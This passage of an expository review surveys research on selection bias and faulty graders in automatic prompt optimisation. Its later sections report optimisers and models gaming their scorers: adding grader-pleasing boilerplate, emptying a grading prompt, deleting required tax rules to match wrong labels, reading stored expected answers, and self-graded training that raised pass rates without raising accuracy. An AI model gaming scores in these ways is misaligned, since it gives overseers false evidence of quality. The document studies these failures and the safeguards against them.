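A second rule picked the winner on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below the simple optimiser. McNemar's test did worse on TREC, where it lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. With 16 items, the smallest gain that passes the one-sided test is 31 points, which means five items corrected and none made wrong. In eight runs with the larger model, one rewrite passed.

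On new items, the first rule gained 0.77 points per single decision compared with accepting any improvement, mainly by accepting fewer rewrites. Over a whole run on TREC, however, rejecting early rewrites hurts the result because most of them are real improvements. Lock-in may also have already kept the simple optimiser from accepting too many rewrites.

Another hypothesis was that larger selection sets would lead to larger real gains. On TREC, the gains were 10.5 and 6.4 points larger with 256 items than with 16. On GSM8K the difference was only 1.6 points, well within chance, and no rule gained more than 3.1 points, so better selection could add little. The last failed hypothesis was that small selection sets would produce Banking77 instructions worse than the starting one. Three exploratory runs had lost 5.4 points on average, but the eight new runs lost only 0.6.

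The bias also appears when the starting prompt is competent. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent TREC instruction, the optimiser reported a gain of 14.8 points with 16 items, but the real change was −1.5. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6. The researchers added four of these eight runs after seeing the first four, and they treat the combined tests as exploratory.

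### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also measured two widely used optimisers. GEPA returns the candidate with the best score on a selection set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions in advance and then searches among them. Qwen3.5-4B was the task model, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. The table gives gains in points, averaged over five runs. A call is one scored answer.

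| Search | 16 items: reported | 16 items: real | 256 items: reported | 256 items: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC, 1,000 calls | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77, 1,000 calls | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K, 1,000 calls | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, TREC, 2,250 calls | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77, 2,250 calls | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, TREC, strong starting prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
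| GEPA, Banking77, strong starting prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The first row overstates the gain by 19.6 points, but selection explains only part of that. The returned prompt scored 14.1 points too high, and the starting prompt scored 5.5 points too low on those 16-item sets. The optimiser did not select the starting prompt, so its error is due to chance and could go the other way with different items.

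These figures show that a developer who reads the gain off the optimiser's own log can be badly misled. More searching makes this worse. With 2,250 calls instead of 1,000, the reported gain on TREC was 6 points higher, while the real gain was slightly lower. This doesn't mean that GEPA's published gains are inflated, because its developers report accuracy on separate test sets.

The MIPROv2 runs show most clearly that a larger selection set can lead to a better prompt, because MIPROv2 chose from practically the same instructions with 16 items as with 256. On TREC, the real gain was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 points with 256. With 16 items, six to nine instructions sometimes tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept whichever came first, which in three of ten runs was the starting prompt.

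GEPA's real gains didn't grow with the size of the selection set. It chose among prompts more reliably with 256 items than with 16, but each full evaluation took 16 times as many calls. After 2,250 calls, GEPA had collected only 9 prompts with the larger set, compared with 91 with the smaller one.

The formula underestimates the bias in GEPA. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. One reason is that GEPA uses the same scores to decide which prompts to develop further, so its candidates are already partly selected.

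### More items per prompt or more prompts

The formula also shows how this trade-off works when a developer tests a single batch of prompts. Suppose there are 1,600 calls to spend on candidates like those in the worked example:

| Prompts tested | Items per prompt | Winner's real advantage over the average candidate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1.7 points | 13.2 points |
| 16 | 100 | 2.4 points | 2.9 points |
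| 4 | 400 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |

The middle option finds the best prompt on average. Testing 100 prompts on 16 items each produces by far the highest reported score but the worst choice of prompt.

In a search that improves prompts step by step, extra items also cost steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, present an optimiser called BudgetAPO for searches with only a few hundred calls. It first runs the starting prompt on 16 items and measures how much the marks vary. It then chooses a number of items that gives each score a standard error of about 10 points, within limits of 10 and 30, and uses those same items for the rest of the run. With two candidates per step, the number of steps is

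(budget − 16 − items) / (2 × items), rounded down.

A budget of 250 calls therefore pays for 11 steps with 10 items each, or 4 steps with 25.

For right-or-wrong marks, the rule gives 25 items if the starting prompt is 50% accurate and 16 if it is 80% accurate. But whether to accept a rewrite depends on how often it and the current prompt get different marks, which the 16 calls don't measure. Two prompts that are both 50% accurate may get different marks on 5% of items or on 50%.

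In tests with five task models and seven benchmarks, BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% on separate test items, and the best of five other optimisers averaged 61.5%. Liu and colleagues also switched off parts of the method on one task model. Using 20 items for every task lowered the average score by 1.8 points, and drawing new items at every step lowered it by 1.4. Most of both losses came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several texts. On the other six benchmarks, the average losses were about 0.6 and 0.1 points, so the evidence for the sizing rule is weak. Most of the benchmarks also involve following instructions, writing code or answering questions rather than sorting texts.

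The clearest lesson is that a budget can be too small for the selection set. With 250 calls, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs, compared with 13% for BudgetAPO. On five of the seven tasks, GEPA's first pass over its selection set alone needed 300 calls. This problem did not occur in Hu and Tang's GEPA runs, which used 16 items and 1,000 calls.

### How much of a gain survives on new items

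Three other studies from October and November 2026 compared gains on selection items with gains on held-out items. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA and SkillOpt on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt edits a document of advice placed before the task. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, present an optimiser that can keep chosen parts of a prompt fixed. They report both kinds of gain for one set of runs on SST-5, a benchmark for sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment.

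| Search | Gain on selection items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra and Mahmud, ten runs on exam questions (MMLU) | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Mitra and Mahmud, seven runs on other tasks | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA, MATH-500, DeepSeek | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500, DeepSeek | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500, Qwen | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 1.3 | −0.8 |
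| SkillOpt, HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA, Qwen | 15.6 | −3.2 |
| Acharya and colleagues, SST-5 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

Across all 17 of Mitra and Mahmud's runs, the average gain was 7.9 points on the selection items and 5.2 on the test items, so about 66% of the gain carried over. (They give 61% in their conclusion, which doesn't match these averages.) Of the 12 runs that improved on the selection items, nine also improved on the test items, and the other three each got one fewer test item right.

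Each run produced at most three new prompts, and eight of the runs returned the last prompt without choosing the best. Choosing the best of three leaves much less room for luck than choosing the best of 91. The study is small, though, with one run per setting and 30 to 66 test items, so 66% is a rough figure.

The prompt generator shouldn't see the held-out items. In a side experiment, test accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser received test items as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't.

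GEPA's gain on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, carried over to held-out problems on both models. On Qwen, accuracy on those problems rose by 7.6 points. Part of the improvement came from clearer rules about answer format, which help on every item. On HotpotQA, the short starting prompt was already hard to improve, and GEPA kept it unchanged for Qwen.

Luck alone probably does not explain SkillOpt's 15.6-point gain on Qwen. The starting advice scored 62.0% on the selection items, while the starting prompt scored 82.2% on the held-out items. With 100 selection items, a 20-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two tests may have run the model differently.

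Giummarra and colleagues also estimated how large a gain luck alone could produce in the four DeepSeek searches. To simulate a candidate, they took the winner's gain or loss on each item, subtracted the average and flipped the signs at random. They simulated as many candidates as the search had scored and kept the best. GEPA's 6.0-point gain on MATH-500, the only one of the four that carried over, exceeded the 4.9 points reached in only 5% of simulations. The other three gains were below the simulated median. Four cases are too few to validate the method, but it uses data that the search has already produced.

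They also give a quick formula that replaces κ with √(2 ln k) for k candidates. Hu and Tang point out that this is accurate only for large k. For four candidates, √(2 ln k) is 1.67, while κ is 1.03.

On SST-5, the winner scored 59.9% on the selection items and 56.3% on the test, while the starting prompt scored 54.0% and 56.2%. The gain was therefore 5.9 points on the selection items and 0.1 on the test. Of the 5.8-point difference, 3.6 points came from the winner's inflated selection score and 2.2 from the starting prompt's low one. Acharya and colleagues also derived a theoretical limit on this kind of error, but for a search of the length they planned it is more than 24 points, which is too large to be useful.

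In these studies, the gains that held up best were large and came from trying few candidate prompts or from a starting prompt with obvious room for improvement. A gain of a few points after trying many candidates on a small set of examples may be entirely due to luck.

### A small set of unused items

The simplest remedy is to run the starting prompt and the final prompt on items the search never used. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 runs with 16 selection items, and some of these runs used the stricter acceptance rules. The real gain across the 151 runs averaged 6.2 points.

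| Estimate of the gain | Extra calls | Average bias | Typical error of one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search's own score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-item check uses a tenth as many calls as the search and removes the average bias. But a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points, as much as the average real gain. A developer who measures a gain of 5 points this way can't be confident that the prompt improved. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.

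A small check can be less accurate than the search score it is meant to check. When the search used 256 selection items, the search score was typically off by 4.7 points and the 64-item estimate by 6.7.

Another option, which needs no new items, is to shrink each winner's measured advantage by the share estimated to be luck, based on the candidates' disagreements. This reduced the average bias to 0.7 points, but a single estimate was still off by 10.7 points. The correction removed too much on TREC, where the first gains were large and real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K.

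Scores on the unused items stay free of selection bias only if nobody uses them to choose a prompt. A developer who runs ten searches and keeps the prompt that scores best on those items has used them as another selection set. New items also can't correct for a scorer that makes the same mistakes on every set.

### SIREN's repeated splits

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate procedure called SIREN. It starts when the search has finished and left a fixed shortlist of prompts, and it needs a separate pool of labelled items:

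1. Run every prompt on the shortlist on the pool.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring part and a test part.
3. Give each prompt a weight based on its accuracy on the scoring part, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' accuracies on the test part.
5. Repeat with new splits and average the results.

Within each split, an item is used either to choose a prompt or to test it, but over many splits most items can be used for both. To get a confidence interval, SIREN repeatedly gives the items random weights and recalculates the result, including the effect on the choice of prompts, without running the search again. In simulations and in tests with eleven models on MMLU-Pro, Xu and colleagues found that the winner's own score could be too optimistic, and that reporting it could change whether a tuned prompt looked better than the default.

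SIREN reports the average accuracy of a rule that picks prompts at random according to their weights, not the accuracy of the prompt that the search returned. In the main experiments, the weights are proportional to e raised to the power of the accuracy, so a prompt with 90% accuracy gets only about 10% more weight than one with 80%. For a shortlist with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%, SIREN would report about 85.2%, barely more than the plain average of 85%, even if the developer will use the 90% prompt.

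A different setting can put nearly all the weight on the best prompt, but the mathematical guarantee requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't directly cover choosing only the highest-scoring prompt. The guarantee also assumes a fixed shortlist, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would vary if the search ran again.

A developer who only wants to know how good one chosen prompt is can run it on the separate pool and report the score. Acharya and colleagues explain that this score needs no correction for the search, because the items in the pool weren't used to choose the prompt. SIREN is more useful for comparing tuning methods or budgets, or when the developer has to use the same pool both to choose among the finalists and to measure the result.

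### Every point on a Pareto front was selected

None of these studies measured the winner's curse along a Pareto front of cost and accuracy. Acharya and colleagues define a penalty for longer prompts but set it to zero in all their runs. What follows is therefore inference from the formula.

A prompt is on the Pareto front because no cheaper prompt matched its score, so each point is the best of a group and its measured accuracy is probably too high. Chance affects the cost figures much less, since the length of the instruction is known exactly and only the length of the answers varies. The measured front therefore probably lies above the true one.

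The trade-off between the points will be wrong if some are overstated more than others, and there are at least two reasons to expect this. The first is that the search may have tried more prompts at some costs than at others. With 16 items and the values from the worked example, the best of 16 long prompts would be overstated by 9.3 percentage points and the best of four short ones by 5.4, giving the long prompt a false advantage of 3.9 percentage points. With 100 items, this advantage falls to about 1.2 percentage points.

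A front can also appear where no trade-off exists. If 110 prompts have different costs but exactly the same true accuracy, the true front is a single point, the cheapest prompt. The measured front, however, includes every prompt that scores higher than all the cheaper ones. If no scores tie, it contains 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/110 prompts on average, or about five. With 100 items and v = 0.05, the highest-scoring prompt would seem about 5.7 points better than the cheapest, so a user could pay several times as much per review for no real improvement.

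A cheap prompt that scores well by chance has the opposite effect. It can dominate a slightly more expensive prompt that is actually better and remove that prompt from the front, much as a lucky instruction blocks later improvements in lock-in.

Büssing and colleagues come closest to measuring the problem, because their approximation gap and noisy R2 metric reflect how well a front holds up on new items. Neither measure shows how much each point is overstated or whether expensive prompts are affected more than cheap ones.

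As with a single prompt, the remedy is to score on unused items, but here every prompt on the front has to be run on them. Running ten prompts on 500 items takes 5,000 calls, which would cost about 11 cents for short instructions at the Mistral prices used earlier. The main expense is the 500 labels, which all ten prompts can share. Choosing the most accurate of the ten by its new score brings back a little of the bias, but only about 0.7 points if the spread and error variance are the same as before.

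## Experiments and a field report on optimising against a faulty scorer

Testing a winning prompt on new items removes the luck from its score, but not the errors the scorer repeats on every set. Random marking errors affect every prompt alike, so with enough items the best prompt still scores highest. But if the scorer passes any wrong answer that has a confident explanation, a prompt that asks for confident explanations scores higher on every set, and adding items makes the search more likely to choose it.

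Calling the same grader repeatedly doesn't remove an error of this kind, and adding other graders helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The models shared so many errors that they were worth about 2.2 independent graders. Their combined verdict was right 72% of the time, 22 points lower than if their errors had been independent.

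### Five candidates and two faulty scorers

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) works through an example with five possible model outputs. The arithmetic is the same if the five candidates are prompts and each one's share is how often the prompt generator writes it.

| Candidate | Share of drafts | True quality | Scorer that overrates rare candidates | Scorer that overrates a common one |
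|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The search draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The probability that it keeps a given candidate is

(share of drafts scoring the same or lower)ⁿ − (share scoring lower)ⁿ.

With the first scorer and eight drafts, for example, candidate c wins with probability 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or 55%. The formula gives these averages:

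| Drafts tried | Rare candidates overrated: score | True quality | Common candidate overrated: score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With the first scorer, a short search more than doubles the true quality, but a longer one undoes most of that gain because it is more likely to find d or e. The score keeps rising throughout. With the second scorer, the search lowers the true quality from the start.

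These scores contain no random error, so scoring each candidate on a million items would give the same table. An equal error in all five scores, such as an extra 0.2, would not change the ranking. But Li found that one GPT-4o grader passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed attempts, depending on which agent had made them.

Limiting the search isn't a reliable defence either. Wahi also models a search that can move only a limited distance from its starting point. The search ends at a true quality of 0.60 with the first scorer but 0.04 with the second, whose error is on a candidate that was already common. The example shows that limiting the search can fail, but doesn't measure how often it does.

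### Prompts optimised with wrong labels

Faulty feedback sometimes does little harm. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave an optimiser wrong answers on three tasks: science questions (GPQA), puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies) and arithmetic with invented operators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet both performed the tasks and wrote the prompts. In each of ten steps, it saw three training items, its own answers and the supposedly correct answers, then revised the prompt.

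For GPQA, the wrong answer was always the option after the right one. For the puzzles it was a random answer, and for the arithmetic it was the right number plus a random integer from −10 to 10. In some runs, each new prompt replaced the old one. In others, the program wrote three prompts at each step, scored them on 50 validation items and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt.

The researchers compared wrong and correct training labels on all three tasks, using two ways of writing the feedback for each, for a total of six comparisons for each kind of run. Power here is the probability of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations).

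| How a new prompt is accepted | Runs per setting | Power of each test | Lowest p-value of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 30 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Only if it scores higher | 5 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

No comparison came near the threshold of 0.0125. The tests with 30 runs are fair evidence against a large loss. Those with five runs provide very little evidence, because they would miss a large loss 88% of the time.

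The better-powered runs also never used a score to choose a prompt. The wrong labels affected only the feedback to the prompt generator, so these runs don't test what happens when prompts are chosen by a faulty score. An exploratory comparison tested this by making the validation labels wrong as well. Accuracy was lower in one of six cases, on arithmetic (p = 0.024, against a threshold of 0.025). With six tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in seven, and there were again only five runs per setting. This evidence therefore doesn't settle whether wrong validation labels do harm.

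Melcer and colleagues think wrong training labels had little effect because the optimiser mostly learns general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short, and rarely learns anything from a particular question. After 100 steps with wrong labels, the prompts still did not make the model reproduce them, even though on GPQA a single rule, to pick the option after the right one, would have matched them all.

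Leaving the labels out of the feedback was worse in one case, Web of Lies, where accuracy fell significantly. Perhaps even a wrong label shows the prompt generator what a valid answer looks like.

One of the best prompts in the study came from a grading error. Some puzzles don't give enough information to tell whether a character is lying, so the right answer is "unknown". A grader model wrongly graded one such puzzle as if it had a definite answer, and the prompt generator turned this into a rule that every puzzle has one. The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because the task model had been answering "unknown" far too often.

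A search for a classification prompt could make the same trade even with perfect labels. If 3% of reviews are "mixed" and the task model overuses that label, a prompt that forbids the label may raise overall accuracy even though the model then misclassifies every mixed review.

### A gain measured by the same graders

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows that prompt optimisation with a noisy grader can find a prompt that scores better on new tasks. The agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. GEPA rewrote the agent's two prompts using 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks.

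A report scores zero if its answer is wrong. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of four parts: whether the links work, whether the sources are relevant, whether they support the claims, and whether the citations are numbered correctly. Code checks the links and the numbering, and small GPT-5 models judge relevance and support.

| Tasks | Starting prompts | Optimised prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
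| 24 validation tasks | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 held-out tasks | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The 95% interval for the held-out gain is 0.051 to 0.107. Two repeats of the search produced gains of 0.130 and 0.112. None of the held-out tasks shared a topic with the others. The larger validation gain is consistent with the selection bias that Hu and Tang measured.

The gain doesn't seem to come from memorised answers. Nearly half of the winning prompts' text consisted of training questions with their answers, but the gain on those questions was only 0.090.

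The held-out test used new tasks but the same scoring procedure as the search. If the optimisation had favoured a style that the graders overrate, the search and held-out scores would both have risen. Wahi therefore treats new items and new graders as separate checks.

Three pieces of evidence suggest that the gain is at least partly real:

- The share of working links, which doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, rose from 0.83 to 0.91 on 200 held-out tasks. The two parts judged by models rose by about as much.
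- One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the graders' marks. On 45 that were compared, the factual-support grader agreed 80% of the time, and seven of its nine errors were too lenient.
- Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 12 tasks and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original graders.

The last two checks are small. If gains vary between tasks as much as they did in the main test, the gain on 12 tasks has a standard error of about 0.09. The human check also reports only one agreement rate for all the citations, but detecting a bias towards the optimised prompts would require comparing error rates between the two sets of reports.

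Lumer and colleagues also varied the scoring, running two searches per version and testing every result on the same 120 tasks. The usual version, which gave the prompt generator each part of the score, gained 0.075. Scoring everything three times gained 0.059, so removing some of the random error didn't produce better prompts. Giving the generator only the total score lost 0.021. Two searches are too few to rank the versions closely, but detailed feedback seems to have mattered more than a steadier score.

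The score did not include cost. In a check of six queries, the optimised prompts used about 193,000 tokens per query, up from 146,000, mainly because the agent read more text.

### A pass rate compared with hidden answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) checked a grader's scores against a set of correct answers that neither the grader nor the training could use. Zhou trained the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, not its prompt. The model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low.

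| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy on hidden answers | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Gap | 50.7 points | 73.5 points |

These figures cover 1,319 test questions, and the results after training are averages of three runs. In one run, the grader's specificity fell from 0.35 to 0.09 while its sensitivity stayed at about 0.96, so J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. When Zhou rewarded exact matches instead of the grader's verdict, the gap didn't grow.

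The change in specificity also invalidates a correction calibrated before the search. With the starting error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an accuracy of 21% for the first pass rate, which is right, but about 90% for the second, when the true accuracy is still 20%.

A version without training is closer to a prompt search. For each of 120 programming problems, a model wrote 16 solutions and a grader picked one. The gap between the grader's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 percentage points with one solution to 59 with 16, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap may well grow more slowly in a prompt search, because one prompt is chosen for all the items instead of one solution for each problem.

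The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and got 76% to 88% of the mathematics problems right, the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, where base accuracy was 89%, the grader slightly understated accuracy. With a Gemma model, the gap grew in three of five runs. For a prompt with 90% accuracy, the limit is 10 points, which is still more than the difference between most finalists.

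Using several graders didn't solve the problem. Even when graders from three developers all had to accept an answer, they passed 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average.

Making the grader write its own answer before comparing it with the model's did help. On a subset of 128 questions, this cut the share of wrong answers it passed from 72% to 1%. The method depends on the grader being able to solve the problems, which this one did 93% of the time when it could reason. On the programming problems, the same change made a weak grader worse. Krumdick and colleagues similarly found that writing a reference first didn't help GPT-4o on questions it couldn't answer.

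### Failures in a production system

Melcer and colleagues used errors they had invented for their experiments. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports errors that turned up over several months of running prompt optimisers on contract review, legal compliance and code quality.

**Matching the grader's vocabulary.** In one compliance task, a grader compared the task model's explanation with a human reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of these terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the task model's precision in finding defects did not change.

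This kind of error distorts a cost-accuracy comparison most. A fixed passage adds few tokens per answer, so a prompt like this one would appear on the Pareto front as accurate and low-cost. A prompt that improved the analysis, perhaps with longer instructions or more reasoning, would be compared against it.

Another search was meant to improve the prompt for a grader that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced all the scoring rules with a placeholder, and the grader returned prose without ratings. The parser recorded each missing rating as a default score of 3. Human ratings tend to lie near the middle of the scale, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the prompt with no scoring rules.

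A parsing fault can also hide an improvement. When a revised prompt asked for a list instead of a single record, the answers were correct but the scoring code crashed on them.

**Inverted labels.** A program converted reviewers' comments into labels by looking for a particular piece of text, and recorded "no violation" when that text was missing. It therefore labelled one agreement without the required tax clauses as compliant. The task model correctly reported the missing clauses but was marked wrong, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt to raise the score.

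Melcer and colleagues' wrong labels had no such effect. One likely reason is that random wrong answers to logic puzzles follow no rule, whereas "don't report missing tax clauses" is easy to put in a prompt. But patterned errors don't always end up in the prompt, as the GPQA labels show. The model's prior knowledge probably matters too, because it already knows a lot about the science questions, while a compliance policy is defined by the prompt.

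**Stored answers.** In early runs, the task model could open files left over from earlier tests, including the expected answers. It scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% once it had no access to files. The same happened on five other suites. Wahi noticed because the model had passed a case so badly written that nobody could have worked out the expected answer from it.

### Six attempts to improve a grader

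Wahi also tried to make the code-quality grader agree better with reference ratings of 54 repositories. Exact agreement is the share of repositories whose two ratings were identical.

| Round | Change to the grader's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
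| 4 | Verification steps | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that fixing the order of the output works but rewriting the rules doesn't. We have good reason to expect the order to matter, because a model that writes the score first can only justify it afterwards.

The conclusion is stronger than the results support. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% is a gain of five repositories, or three compared with the starting prompt. Even if all five were corrected errors and no other repository got worse, the exact paired test would give p = 0.06. The earlier rounds differ from each other by one or two repositories, which is too few to show that rewriting the rules is useless.

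*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that grading rules fitted to real outcomes pass fewer failures. The useful distinction may be between rules tested against results and rules that someone only expects to help.

Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. The other 39 ratings came from a model tuned to be within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average, so most of the table measures agreement between two models. The final prompt reached 80% exact agreement on a tuning subset of 15 repositories.

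The rest of the field report has similar limits. It has one author, and all the models belong to one family. Most of the suites have fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate comes from a single run, and outsiders can't rerun the system. Wahi came across the failures while doing other work, so the report is good evidence that each of them can happen, but it can't show how common they are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites the same cases, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

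### Safeguards and their gaps

Wahi's later system separates the models that propose a change from the program that tests and applies it. A reviewing model reads each proposed edit, but fixed checks can still reject an edit it approves.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs without file access | Reading stored answers | Ordinary marking errors |
| Separate models for diagnosis, editing and review, none able to apply a change | One model approving its own edit | Edits written to please the reviewer, which gives feedback on up to three attempts |
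| Code checks: usually two edits and one example at most, and a prompt that still parses | Emptied prompts and broken output formats | A harmful edit in a valid format |
| Held-out cases that the models never see | Fitting the training cases | Errors that the grader makes on both sets |
| An impossible case that triggers an audit if the task model passes it | Leaked answers | Cheating that skips that case |

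After these checks, the program reruns the training cases and keeps the edit if the pass rate hasn't fallen. The rule is mechanical, but in several suites the pass rate comes from a language model. Under this rule, the fixed passage of standard terms counted as a large improvement. Deleting the tax rules also counted as one, because the labels were wrong. Held-out labels from the same conversion program would have had the same fault. According to Wahi, the problems without a mechanical solution include the grader confusing minor defects with serious ones and rejecting valid explanations in unfamiliar words.

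Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejected or reversed changes. Six were edits that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases catches some bad edits. But the 13 changes also include the emptied grading prompt, which Wahi reports the program had selected and only a human audit caught.

The strongest evidence that the system's gains carry over to new cases comes from its largest suite. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, a net gain of two cases, on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers a coincidence unlikely, but two cases are too few to rule it out, and a better score on either set could still reflect the grader's biases.

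In that run, writing and reviewing the edit took about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite took about 45 million, so another model call to review the edit would add almost nothing to the bill. A human reviewer would cost more but would only need to read the edit and a sample of the answers whose marks it changed. In the tax case, a reviewer could have seen from the edit alone that required rules were gone.
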